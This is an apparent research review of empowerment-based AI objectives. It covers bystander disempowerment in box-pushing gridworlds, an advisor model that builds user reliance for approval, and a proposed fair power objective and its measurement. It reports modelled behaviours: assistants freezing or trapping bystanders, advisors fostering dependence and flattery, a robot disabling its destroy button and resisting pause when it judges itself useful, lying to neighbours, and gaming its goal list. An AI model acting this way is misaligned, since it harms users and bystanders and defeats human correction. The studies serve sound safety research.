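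Sturgeon and colleagues' benchmark rewards an assistant for asking what the user means when a request is unclear, whereas Ellis and colleagues want Empower to avoid questions because questions interrupt the user's work. The choice between these approaches should depend on how much harm a wrong guess would do. A programmer can reject a bad line of code with one key, so stopping the suggestion early is usually enough, but an agent that is about to spend someone's money should ask.

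They also differ over learning. Sturgeon and colleagues relate learning to empowerment because learning increases what a person can do later. A beginner's first loops are among the easiest code for a language model to predict, so an assistant trained with Empower would tend to write them. The beginner would reach the next decision sooner but get less practice writing the code to carry it out.

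## How an assistant that empowers one person can disempower another

A scheduling assistant that keeps reserving the best meeting rooms gives its manager more freedom and the rest of the office less. This can happen without anyone intending it, because the assistant's objective includes only the manager's options. The colleagues are bystanders, people whom an assistant affects while it serves someone else. In 2025, Yang and colleagues first measured how much control bystanders lose, and they have since revised the study and added a theorem.

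### Measuring a bystander's loss

A bystander can lose options for reasons unrelated to the assistant, for instance by walking into a corner. Yang and colleagues therefore compare the trained assistant with a reference assistant in the same surroundings. In their tests, the reference assistant acts at random. Bystander disempowerment is

D = J(reference) − J(trained), with J = E[ Σ γᵗ E_B(sₜ) ],

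where E_B(sₜ) is the bystander's effective empowerment, based on their actual behaviour, at step *t*. The trained assistant disempowers the bystander if *D* is positive.

This definition depends on what the bystander's own actions achieve, not just on where the bystander ends up. Suppose a robot takes a hospital patient to the garden every afternoon, whatever the patient does. The patient still reaches the garden but cannot influence whether they go. Older measures of side effects, which check whether states are still reachable, could miss this loss.

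The theorem is about actions that raise the user's present and future empowerment and lower the bystander's, compared with what the reference assistant would do. It shows that the bystander loses empowerment overall if the trained assistant takes such actions often enough. Suppose it takes five more of them than the reference assistant would, and each lowers the bystander's empowerment by at least 0.4 bits, for a total loss of at least 2 bits. If everything else the assistant does restores at most 1.5 bits, the bystander is at least 0.5 bits worse off.

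The proof is little more than a sum. It assumes that the assistant takes the harmful actions and doesn't predict when it will. The user's gain isn't part of that sum, but it explains why an assistant trained to help the user would choose these actions. Yang and colleagues also give a more concrete case, in which the assistant controls a bottleneck. If all of a bystander's routes run through one passage, the assistant can block them all with a single box.

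### Boxes on a small grid

Yang and colleagues tested this on five-by-five grids with walls, movable boxes, a user, a bystander and an assistant. The user and the bystander each headed for their own goal, and when either reached it, a new one appeared elsewhere. Neither got a reward from the other's failure.

The assistant came in four versions. Two stood on the grid and could move only an adjacent box, one by pushing and the other by pushing or pulling. The third had no body and could move any box. The fourth could also freeze the bystander for three steps. The researchers generated 100 layouts for each version and trained assistants with one of two objectives, either the user's empowerment or goal inference, which was the likelihood that the user would reach their goal. An appendix lists that goal among the things the goal-inference assistant could observe. The table gives the share of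 layouts in which the assistant disempowered the bystander.

| What the assistant could do | Empowerment | Goal inference |
|---|---|---|
| Move a neighbouring box (two versions) | 43% and 56% | 49% and 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

With 100 layouts each, the differences in the first row could easily be due to chance, but those in the other two rows could not. Both objectives leave the bystander out, so knowing what the user wants doesn't protect bystanders. In these tests, it made things worse for them when the assistant was more capable.

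The two objectives differ sharply when the assistant can freeze a bystander, probably because freezing is useful to a goal-directed assistant on almost any layout. An assistant that knows the goal can freeze the bystander when the user's path is clear, so that the bystander can't step into it. An assistant that maximizes empowerment gains less from freezing because its measure covers only the next three steps. A distant bystander hardly affects that measure, and one frozen close to the user becomes an obstacle. Freezing also uses a turn in which the assistant could have moved a box.

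If a freeze lasts as long as the horizon, nothing the bystander tries can change where they are when the horizon ends, so their empowerment is zero, the lowest possible value.

An assistant trained only on the user's empowerment can still learn to freeze the bystander. In one hand-designed layout from the earlier version of the study, such an assistant froze the bystander more often as training went on.

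Using a random assistant as the reference may also make the empowerment objective look better than it is. A random assistant that can freeze people will sometimes do so. If freezing were one of 20 equally likely actions, the bystander would be unable to move about 14 per cent of the time. A trained assistant that rarely froze anyone could then seem to help the bystander, even if the bystander would be better off with no assistant.

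### How the bystander loses control

The assistants disempowered bystanders in four ways, the most direct of which was freezing them. They also blocked a bystander's route with a box, narrowed a passage so that the bystander had fewer ways through, or left the bystander trapped. Even neglect can count as disempowerment, because a random assistant will sometimes free a trapped bystander by accident, while a trained one has no reason to.

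In one layout, the assistant freed the user by pushing a box to the right, which shut the bystander in a hallway. It could have helped the user just as much by stepping aside. It could also have pulled the box back afterwards, but its objective did not reward doing so.

Weaker assistants weren't reliably safer. In the earlier version's examples, an assistant that could only push boxes helped the user less than one that could also pull them, but disempowered the bystander about as much. A push-only assistant can't undo some of its mistakes. An assistant without a body can't get in anyone's way itself, which may partly explain the lower rates in the empowerment column.

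### Adding the bystander to the objective

An obvious remedy is to have the assistant maximize the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. Yang and colleagues credit this joint objective to *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Social Empowerment for Coordination and Communication* (van der Heiden et al., 2020), a study of agents that cooperate on a task.

Suppose a box traps the user in a corner next to a hallway that the bystander needs. The assistant can leave the box where it is, push it into the hallway, or pull it into the user's part of the grid, where it takes up some of the space.

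| What the assistant does | User | Bystander | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves the box | 0 bits | 2 bits | 2 bits |
| Pushes it into the hallway | 3 bits | 0 bits | 3 bits |
| Pulls it towards the user | 2 bits | 2 bits | 4 bits |

An assistant that serves only the user pushes the box into the hallway. An assistant with the joint objective pulls the box instead, which leaves the user with 1 bit less empowerment than pushing would, and the bystander with 2 bits more. If the box can't be pulled, this assistant also pushes it into the hallway, and the bystander loses all empowerment.

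Yang and colleagues tested the joint objective on 110 variations of one map, with the same walls and boxes but different positions for the goal and the key needed to enter it. An assistant that maximized only the user's empowerment disempowered the bystander in 106 of them. In the other four, the goal was in the hallway and the assistant couldn't block it with the box. With the joint objective, the assistant raised the bystander's empowerment in 52 per cent of the 106 layouts and had no significant effect on it in the rest. (An appendix to the earlier version counts 51 layouts with an increase and 55 without, which would make it 48 per cent.) Where the bystander gained, their empowerment was only about 2 per cent higher than with a random assistant.

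The joint objective also significantly lowered the user's reward and raised the bystander's. In the one layout that Yang and colleagues examined in detail, both people still did better than with a random assistant, so the user lost only part of the assistant's help. Whether this loss is a fault depends on whom the assistant should serve. A person who has paid for an assistant may object to sharing it, but few people would defend a robot that traps a stranger to save its owner a few steps.

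Summing people's empowerment also treats 4 bits for one person and none for another as equal to 2 bits each. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) tries to solve this by combining people's power in a fairer way. To compute the sum, the assistant must also know what each bystander could do, which Yang and colleagues think is unrealistic when there are many bystanders.

### What the grids leave out

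These percentages don't estimate how often real assistants harm bystanders, because the program that generated the layouts started the user in a spot where boxes could trap them and placed the remaining boxes away from the bystander's shortest path. Moving boxes could therefore help the user a lot while blocking the bystander's clear path.

The simulated people were also fixed route-planning programs. A real bystander would complain, move the box or bring an assistant of their own. These responses could reduce the harm or start a contest between assistants, and the experiments can't show which.

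The estimate of empowerment used in the experiments is cruder than the definition. It varies only a person's first action, assumes that everyone moves at random after that, and checks the person's position after three steps. In a long corridor, someone who can step left, step right or stay put can reach seven cells in three steps, which gives them 2.81 bits of empowerment. The estimate would be 0.33 bits, because the two random steps hide most of the first step's effect. This is adequate for detecting a blocked corridor, but it would miss slower losses, such as a colleague's declining influence at work.

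### When the person who gets the advice loses control

An assistant can take control from someone, even its own user, just by giving advice. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (Oberman, 2026) analyses an AI advisor that can only talk. Researchers have long proposed such systems as a safe design, because a person is free to ignore the advice. Oberman's example is a driver who starts asking an assistant for directions. The directions are usually right, so the driver stops checking them. A year later, the driver follows every turn and couldn't reconstruct the route alone. The driver's goals haven't changed, but the driver no longer overrules the assistant.

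In the model, ε is the fraction of the person's behaviour that follows the advice. The rest of the time, the person does what they would have done anyway. After each round,

ε(next) = (1 − δ) ε + η (1 − ε),

where η is how strongly the latest message builds reliance and δ is how fast reliance fades. If every message builds reliance at η = 0.1 and δ is 0.05, ε levels off at two-thirds.

Oberman measures the person's power by the value they can guarantee themselves whatever the advisor says. Oberman considers empowerment in bits inadequate because it doesn't show whether people have lost anything they care about. Suppose someone does a hard but worthwhile task every day, worth 1, and the advisor can steer them to an easy and worthless one. They can guarantee themselves only 1 − ε per day. This is true even if the advisor does no damage because it always recommends the worthwhile task, since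 the person could not fully resist if the advice changed.

Oberman proves that the guarantee never rises as ε grows, provided that the advisor can recommend anything the person might have done anyway. An advisor with more influence can then use the extra influence to recommend what the person would have done anyway, so it can do everything a less influential advisor could, and its worst case is at least as bad.

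### Why an advisor would build reliance

The advisor in the model is rewarded for the user's approval and doesn't seek power for its own sake. Oberman assumes that people who rely on an advisor rate the same answer more highly, by α for each unit of ε. In each round, the advisor either gives the most helpful answer or sends a slightly less useful message that builds reliance but earns *c* less approval.

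Building reliance is thus an investment. If reliance doesn't fade, the first such message raises approval by αη in every later round, which is worth αηγ/(1 − γ) in total. This exceeds the cost when

γ > c / (αη + c).

With α = 1 and both *c* and η at 0.1, the threshold is 0.5. An advisor with a discount factor of 0.45 always gives the helpful answer. One with 0.55 builds reliance for two rounds, until ε is 0.19, and then stops because each further message would gain too little. One with 0.99 continues until ε is about 0.99.

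The length of the relationship can matter as much as the advisor's patience. Suppose η is only 0.01, γ is 0.95, and the advisor's influence returns to zero after each session. In a 15-round session, a reliance-building message in the first round adds 0.097 of approval, less than the 0.1 penalty for sending it. In a 16-round session, it adds 0.102. The advisor's best policy therefore changes between 15 and 16 rounds, although its reward function is the same.

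This is an example of instrumental convergence that doesn't depend on averaging over random goals, the step that critics of the power-seeking theorems dispute. It requires only one goal, approval, which developers do use in training, but it also requires specific assumptions about how people respond to advice.

### Which safeguards work in the model

Checking at launch that the advisor has little influence doesn't guarantee that its influence will stay small, because the conversation itself changes ε, the most that a single message can shift behaviour. Checking each message against the current value of ε doesn't help either, because no message can exceed it.

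A cap on ε that the advisor can't change limits how much of the guarantee the person loses, but it doesn't undo harm already done. Suppose the cap is 0.05 and the advisor keeps steering someone towards an irreversible mistake, such as selling the family home. The chance that they have avoided it after 50 rounds is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8 per cent.

If sessions are short enough, erasing the advisor's influence between them removes the advisor's reason to build reliance. It doesn't limit the influence an advisor could gain within one session, and 14 messages with η at 0.1 would bring ε to 77 per cent. A cap limits good advice as well as bad, and an assistant that forgets its user is less useful.

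### Do people behave like this?

Oberman describes the model as a caricature. It treats reliance as a single number, though someone may trust an assistant about traffic and not about money. It keeps people's goals fixed and leaves out the loss of skill through disuse, which neither safeguard would prevent. It also excludes people who use advice as information, such as a driver who infers from a recommended turn that there is traffic ahead and picks a third route. Such people can guarantee themselves at least as much as the people in the model can.

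Users may approve of an assistant even when it makes them more reliant on it. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude for the risk that they could distort users' beliefs, replace their value judgements, or lead them to act against their values. Severe risks were rare, and the most common, distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. But in a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe risk got a higher share of positive ratings than average. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) similarly found, in two experiments with 1,604 people, that participants rated flattering answers as better and were more willing to use the flattering model again.

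If an advisor loses nothing by sending messages that build reliance, the threshold for γ falls to zero, and the advisor would gain from sending them even in a two-round session. Flattery isn't quite the same as influence, since a flatterer mostly endorses what the person already wanted to do. Oberman's model still covers flattery, because a message can build reliance while recommending what the person would have done anyway.

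In Sharma and colleagues' view, someone who relies on GPS and can no longer navigate by the stars is not disempowered, because they can still act on their values. By Oberman's measure, a driver who follows every GPS direction has lost power, even if the directions are always good. Oberman's measure is better suited to an advisor whose aims might change or were never known, while Sharma and colleagues' is closer to what most people would call harm.

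An advisor may also not be able to steadily build reliance in some users. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026), people made a series of personal finance decisions with an AI advisor. Those who considered themselves experts accepted its advice less and less often, even though the advice was always appropriate. The researchers attribute this to the effort of repeatedly weighing advice against one's own judgement. The decline was smaller when the advisor sometimes gave no advice, so an advisor trained to gain influence over confident people might learn to advise them less often.

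## Measuring human power by the goals people could attain

A simple example demonstrates Oberman's complaint that bits don't show whether people can still get what they care about. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) describes an environment that works like a hall with four rooms, one of which a person wants to enter. A robot controls the doors and a board of seven switches, which do nothing except stay up or down. It can let the person work the doors or the switches, but not both. The person has three steps.

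| | Switches work | Doors work |
|---|---|---|
| Choices at each step in the hall | Flip one of 7 switches, or wait | Enter one of 4 rooms, or wait |
| Different courses of events in three steps | 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 | 13 |
| Empowerment | 9 bits | 3.70 bits |
| Rooms the person can enter | None | All four |

When the doors work, only 13 courses of events are possible, because the person can enter one of four rooms at one of three moments or never leave the hall. A robot that maximizes the person's empowerment therefore keeps the doors shut. It would also keep them shut if it counted only final states, since the switches would then give 6 bits and the doors 2.32. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove that the switches give more empowerment than the doors whenever they outnumber the goals, and that the difference grows without limit as the designer adds switches or steps. One of Cannell's readers had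 made a similar objection with the example of the box that encrypts everything a person does.

Effective empowerment avoids this mistake. Someone who only ever tries the doors has 0 bits while the doors are shut, because their actions have no effect, and 2 bits when the doors work. But if they flipped switches at random, they could raise the figure for the board to 9 bits.

Some researchers still maximize empowerment. In *Scaling Empowered Agents*, Ji, Lin and colleagues (2026) treat it as the number of skills an agent can carry out from its present state, and an agent trained this way built a house in Crafter. That agent was not serving anyone, but an assistant that counted its user's skills this way would need a reason to exclude flipping the fifth switch.

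### From one goal to everyone's power

Jobst Heitzig and Ram Potham propose replacing channel capacity with a measure of what people could attain. Like Salge and Polani, they want a robot that protects people without first learning what each of them wants. In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, they build the robot's objective in five steps:

1. For each person and each possible goal, estimate the chance that the person would attain the goal if they pursued it. A goal is a set of states, such as all the states in which the person is in the study. Delay lowers the score, so a goal that is certain but *n* steps away scores γⁿ.
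2. Combine a person's scores, *C*, into their individual power, I = log₂ Σ C^ζ. The sum runs over the possible goals, and ζ is greater than 1.
3. Combine everyone's individual power at one moment into P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξI). The sum runs over people, and ξ sets how strongly the robot avoids inequality.
4. Combine all future moments into long-term power, L = −log₂ E[(Σ γᵗ 2^(−ηPₜ))^ρ]. Here *t* counts steps into the future, E averages over what might happen, and γ is the robot's own discount. The robot avoids ups and downs in people's power more strongly if η is high, and uncertainty about it if ρ is high.
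5. Choose each action with a probability proportional to 2^(βQ), where *Q* is a similar average of the long-term power that would follow the action.

Someone who can attain any of *k* goals for certain has log₂ *k* bits of individual power, which is also their empowerment if those goals are the only outcomes. The two measures differ when outcomes are uncertain. Suppose one button produces A or B at random and another produces C or D. The buttons give their user 1 bit of empowerment, as much as two buttons that reliably produce one thing each. With ζ = 2, the value Heitzig and Potham favour, the user's individual power is log₂(4 × ¼), or 0 bits, because no goal is better than an even chance. Two reliable buttons still give 1 bit. (These examples leave out the goal of being where one already is. The full proposal includes it, which keeps anyone's individual power from falling below zero.)

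Individual power resembles POWER, except that POWER assumes optimal behaviour, while Heitzig and Potham model how people really behave, including their mistakes.

Step 5 is called soft maximization because the robot usually, but not always, takes the action that looks best. With β at 5, it chooses an action 32 times as often as one worth one bit less. Heitzig and Potham want this restraint because their formulas will almost certainly miss some subtle aspects of power, and a robot that fully maximized the power they measure might sacrifice the aspects they miss.

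### What the axioms settle

Most of the axioms come from decision theory and welfare economics. For individual power, Heitzig and Potham require that:

- it makes no difference which goal is which
- adding an unreachable goal changes nothing
- delaying all goals equally doesn't change which of two situations is better
- making a likely goal likelier at the expense of an unlikely one increases power
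- power in two unrelated situations adds up

They prove that these axioms and some technical conditions allow only the formula in step 2, apart from the choice of units and ζ. For combining people, the axioms require that names don't matter, that adding someone with unlimited power changes nothing, and that moving power from a stronger person to a weaker one is an improvement. These and a few other axioms lead to the formula in step 3.

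The axioms settle less in the other steps. In step 1 they allow many formulas, and Heitzig and Potham use the simplest. In step 4 they allow three ways to combine moments and three ways to handle uncertainty, and Heitzig and Potham choose the ones that make the robot prefer steady and predictable power. These choices are reasonable, but someone who accepted all the axioms could still build a robot that behaved differently.

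### Two people

Unlike the simple sum that Yang and colleagues tested, the formula in step 3 depends on how power is divided. Suppose a robot can share out the use of a workshop between Ada and Ben in several ways. With ξ = 1, their combined power is:

| Ada | Ben | Simple sum | Combined power, *P* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 bits | 0 bits | 4 bits | −0.09 bits |
| 2 bits | 2 bits | 4 bits | 1 bit |
| 1 bit | 1 bit | 2 bits | 0 bits |
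| 20 bits | 0 bits | 20 bits | Just below 0 bits |

In the top row, 2⁻⁴ + 2⁰ is 1.0625, and the negative of its logarithm is −0.09. The robot prefers Ada and Ben having 1 bit each to Ada having 20 bits and Ben none. If both start with 1 bit, no gain for Ada would make up for taking Ben's last choice away. With ξ = 2, unlimited gains for three other people wouldn't make up for it either.

The rule is less strict for people who have many options. If Ada and Ben can each attain 100 goals, giving Ada two more makes up for taking one from Ben. If Ada can already attain 200 and Ben 100, she must gain five to make up for his loss of one.

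Under this formula, adding a person lowers combined power unless that person's power is unlimited. For example, one person with 2 bits has a combined power of 2 bits, and adding a second person with 2 bits lowers it to 1. A robot that could influence how many people there are would therefore have a reason to discourage births. Combined power would also depend on whether the dead stay in the sum with no power or are removed from it, because removing them would raise the total. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that problems of population ethics are likely to arise in very large settings, as they do in welfare theory.

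### Menus, confirmations and off switches

Heitzig and Potham prove several results about how such a robot would behave, all in very small models with one person. One result concerns how many options to offer a person who picks the item they want 7.4 times as often as any particular wrong one. That person has 0.63 bits of individual power with two items, 1.09 bits with six and 0.65 bits with twenty, so the robot would most likely offer six. A robot that maximized empowerment would prefer twenty, worth 4.32 bits, because channel capacity doesn't account for the person's mistakes.

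Another result concerns orders given by mistake. Suppose the person wants the robot to do A or B and gives the wrong answer one time in ten. If the robot obeys immediately, each goal scores 0.89 (with γ at 0.99). If it asks for confirmation once and starts again when the two answers differ, the score rises to 0.96. Asking for confirmation a second time would lower the score slightly, because it takes time and gives the person another chance to make a mistake. Heitzig and Potham add that if the action is irreversible, waiting also lets the person change their mind. The robot still obeys in the end, because otherwise the person would have no choice.

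A robot that can make binding promises would also do at least as well by committing to the policy it would follow anyway, because a person who knows how the robot will react can plan better. The proof assumes that the person is perfectly rational and that the robot always chooses the action it rates highest, rather than just choosing higher-rated actions more often.

The most important result for safety concerns off switches. The robot can enable or disable a button that pauses it and another that destroys it. Each working button gives the person an extra choice, but a paused or destroyed robot can't help them. Heitzig and Potham conclude that the robot will usually disable the destroy button, since destruction would end its help permanently. It will enable the pause button unless its help is very valuable or the person is too likely to press it. In their numerical example, the robot's help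 raises the person's power from 90 bits to 100, and the robot enables the pause button only if the person's chance of pressing it at each step is below about 1 in 11.

The calculation behind that figure doesn't match their objective. It uses −1/*y* as the value of *y* bits of power, but the formula in step 4 gives −1/2ʸ with the same parameters. Under their formula, the chance has to be below about 1 in 1,000. If the robot's help is worth only 3 bits, the limit is about 14 per cent, and if it is worth 1 bit, the robot lets the person pause it no matter how often they do so. The robot is therefore least willing to accept correction when it believes it is most useful, which is when a mistaken belief would be most dangerous.

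Heitzig and Potham suggest building in an assumption that the robot may break down or become corrupted at any moment, which should make it less willing to let people depend on it. They haven't analysed how this assumption would affect the buttons.

### Behaviour argued but not proved

Heitzig and Potham base other predictions on informal arguments. They expect the robot to follow social norms that help people reach their goals, because people make their plans expecting others to follow those norms. For example, a robot that ignored the custom of passing on one side of a corridor would keep bumping into people and slowing them down. Heitzig and Potham also expect the robot to share resources equally if power rises steadily with resources.

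They allow that the robot may choose an unequal split when a small share is almost useless, even though its objective penalizes inequality. Suppose a person's power in bits is the square of their resources, and the robot has one unit to divide between two people. Half a unit each gives both people 0.25 bits and a combined power of −0.75. Giving everything to one person raises the combined power to −0.58, so the robot does that.

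Some of the expected behaviour is less welcome. The robot might allow or even encourage people to hold false beliefs about one another if this helped them cooperate. Suppose two neighbours would each help repair a shared road only if they expected the other to help. The robot could tell each that the other had already agreed. Heitzig and Potham suggest a penalty for the gap between what people believe about others and what the robot's model predicts. The robot might also gain more power than the people it serves, for instance by doing research that only it can understand. Heitzig and Potham consider it debatable whether this matters as long as people gain power too.

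The robot would also withhold dangerous things from people unless it thought they probably wouldn't harm themselves. Critics found this paternalism in Cannell's proposal, and measuring power by the goals people could attain doesn't avoid it. The measure now includes a mountaineer's goal of reaching the summit, but a fall would put that goal and many others out of reach.

An earlier version of the proposal, *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025), includes a small experiment. A locked door separated a simulated person from the place they wanted to reach. The robot didn't know which place that was and treated every open cell as a possible goal. In all five training runs, it learned to fetch a key, unlock the door and move out of the way. This shows that a program can learn from the objective, at least on a small grid. But a robot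 that simply counted reachable cells would probably have done the same, so the experiment didn't test what is new about the measure. It also couldn't test fairness, because it included only one person.

### From attainment to empowerment

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues connect individual power to empowerment by way of goal revelation. Goal revelation is the mutual information between a person's goal and the trajectory that results from pursuing it. It measures how much an observer could learn about what the person wanted by watching what happened. They prove that

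floor set by attainment ≤ goal revelation ≤ influence the person exerts ≤ empowerment.

Empowerment can't be less than the influence a person actually exerts, because it is the maximum of that influence over every way they could behave, including the way they do behave. The influence they exert, also measured in bits, can't be less than goal revelation, because a goal can affect the world only through the person's actions.

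The floor comes from imagining an observer who guesses that the person wanted whatever they ended up with. If no outcome satisfies two goals, this observer is right at least as often as the person succeeds. A standard result, Fano's inequality, turns a rate of correct guesses into a minimum amount of information. For *N* equally likely goals that the person attains with average probability *c*, the floor is

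B = log₂ N − h(c) − (1 − c) log₂(N − 1),

where h(c) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability *c*. If *c* is less than 1/*N*, which is no better than guessing, the floor is zero. With four rooms, it is 2 bits if the person always succeeds, 1.37 bits if they succeed nine times in ten, and zero if they succeed one time in four. When ζ is greater than 1, the calculation uses 2ᴵ/*N* in place of *c*, which makes the floor a little lower.

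Individual power can be higher than empowerment. For the two-way switch that goes wrong one time in ten, individual power with ζ = 1 is log₂(0.9 + 0.9), or 0.85 bits, while empowerment and the floor are both 0.53 bits.

### Why the reverse doesn't hold

A person can have high empowerment without revealing anything about their goal. Suppose only the switches in the hall work, and someone tries a door. Nothing happens, whichever room they want, so an observer learns nothing about their goal even though they have 9 bits of empowerment.

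High goal revelation doesn't guarantee that people attain anything either. Suppose a drinks machine has one button for tea and one for coffee. It delivers the right drink nine times in ten and otherwise jams. If customers are equally likely to want either drink, an observer who sees the result learns 0.9 bits on average about what the customer wanted, because the result shows which drink that was unless the machine jams. Now suppose someone swaps the wires, so that the tea button delivers coffee and the coffee button delivers tea.

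| | Correct wiring | Swapped wiring |
|---|---|---|
| Goal revelation | 0.9 bits | 0.9 bits |
| Customers who get the drink they want | 90% | 0% |
| Floor set by attainment | 0.53 bits | 0 bits |

An observer who knows about the swap can still tell what each customer wanted. A measure that stays the same when the goals trade places cannot detect the fault, so an assistant that maximized goal revelation would have no reason to repair the machine. Effective empowerment has the same weakness here, because customers who always press the button for the drink they want exert 0.9 bits of influence with either wiring.

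This example is consistent with the theorem of Myers and colleagues, which says that effective empowerment guarantees the user some reward, because the theorem assumes a user who is more likely to choose actions that actually bring more reward. Such a user would have noticed the swap and pressed the other button. Real customers would also learn to do this after getting the wrong drink a few times, so the example matters most for choices that people make only once, or whose results they see much later.

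Goal revelation can also be low when nothing is wrong. If a hundred different goals lead people to behave in only two ways, an observer can learn at most 1 bit about their goals, even if everyone gets what they want. For example, commuters with very different evening plans may all take one of two trains.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also propose a way to monitor assistants already in use, which works even if goals overlap. It needs the share of sessions in which users attained their goal, *p*, and the chance that a session's outcome would satisfy a goal picked at random, *q*. Goal revelation is then at least

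p log₂(p/q) + (1 − p) log₂[(1 − p)/(1 − q)].

If users succeed in 80 per cent of sessions (*p* = 0.8) and an average outcome satisfies 2 of 20 possible goals (*q* = 0.1), the result is 1.97 bits, out of a maximum of 4.32 for 20 goals. To calculate *p*, a developer needs to know what each user wanted, and *p* alone is a more direct measure of whether users are getting it. The formula can also give a positive result when users fail more often than they would by chance. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues warn against using the formula as a reward in training, because that would corrupt the measurement.

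### Fifty thousand random states

The hall and the drinks machine are extreme cases, so Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also compared the measures in 1,000 randomly generated environments with 50 states each. In every state, a person chose among eight actions, each with five possible outcomes whose probabilities were random. Any outcome could be the person's goal, and they always took the action most likely to produce it.

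The inequalities held in all 50,000 states, as the theorem requires. Empowerment averaged 0.585 bits, goal revelation 0.497 bits and the floor 0.274 bits. The state with the highest empowerment also had the highest goal revelation in 57.8 per cent of the environments, and the state with the highest goal revelation also had the highest floor in 41.8 per cent.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues compare this agreement to a coin flip, but that understates it, because two random rankings of 50 states would agree on the best state only 2 per cent of the time. The disagreements were also mostly small. On average, the state with the highest floor had more goal revelation than about 96 per cent of the states in its environment. But these environments had no useless switches or swapped wires, and the rankings agreed less often as the number of actions and outcomes grew. The simulation suggests that empowerment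 is a fair stand-in for attainment when everything a person can affect is something they might want, but most real places contain much that nobody wants to affect.

### Who writes the list of goals?

The switches count as useless only because the list of goals leaves them out. If the designer added every final setting of the board to the list, the person could attain 64 of them. Individual power would then be 6 bits for the switches and 2.32 bits for the doors, so the new measure would wrongly rank the switches higher, as the old one did.

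Heitzig and Potham recognize that the list can distort the results, for example if some goals come in many more variants than others. One remedy they consider is to drop the list and count every possible continuation of events as a goal. In the hall, this would bring the problem back, because the switches would score more than 9 bits and the doors less than 5 if delay hardly matters. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues' example therefore supports individual power only if someone has already decided what is worth wanting.

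Economists met this difficulty long before, in 1990, when Pattanaik and Xu showed in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice* that three plausible axioms make the amount of freedom depend only on the number of options, a principle they called naive. Individual power likewise depends only on the number of goals when every goal on the list can be attained with certainty. Forty nearly identical toothpastes add up to 5.3 bits if each counts as a separate goal, but 0 bits if they all count as one.

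Heitzig and Potham were inspired by the capability approach of the economist and philosopher Amartya Sen, which judges people's lives by what they can do and be. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sen's Capability Approach* explains that a theory of justice based on it would need a metric that specifies which capabilities are valuable and a rule for distributing them. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum supplied a metric by deriving a list of central capabilities from the requirements of human dignity. Heitzig and Potham have a detailed rule but no comparable list. They suggest extracting possible goals from large language models, which would avoid collecting data about each person. Such a list would probably represent common goals well but miss unusual ones, and the robot would have no reason to protect a goal that wasn't on it.

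If a robot helped to decide what counts as a goal, it could also raise everyone's score by adding goals that they attain anyway. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues say that a robot maximizing attainment can game the choice of goals in this way, and they have announced a companion paper on the problem and a possible fix. The paper does not seem to have appeared yet.

### Mistakes about people

The robot also needs a model of how people would pursue goals they may never have had, and errors in that model lead to bad decisions. In the menu example, suppose the robot's model predicts that people pick the right item 20 times as often as any wrong one, when the true figure is 7.4. The robot would offer about 19 items instead of six, and people would get what they wanted 29 per cent of the time instead of 60. Heitzig and Potham warn that training could produce convenient but inaccurate models. Ruiz-Serra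 and colleagues' guarantee has the same limitation, because it applies to the real person only if the model of that person is accurate.

Even with a perfect model, the robot wouldn't know what someone wants now. In the hall with two blocked doors, it would still clear the wrong one for a user who wants the study. Heitzig and Potham suggest, as a compromise, that the robot give more weight to goals that a person's behaviour suggests are more likely. But the robot would then be inferring goals again, and could get them wrong.

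Ruiz-Serra and colleagues do not claim that empowerment, goal revelation or individual power is a safe objective by itself. Heitzig and Potham think an objective like theirs might be safer than maximizing an ordinary reward, but they call for independent researchers to try to break it. They also describe a more modest use, in which an assistant does its user's tasks as usual but may take only actions that it doesn't expect to reduce people's combined power in the long run. The measure would then limit the assistant's actions without setting its goals, though the assistant could still exploit any loss of power that the measure missed.
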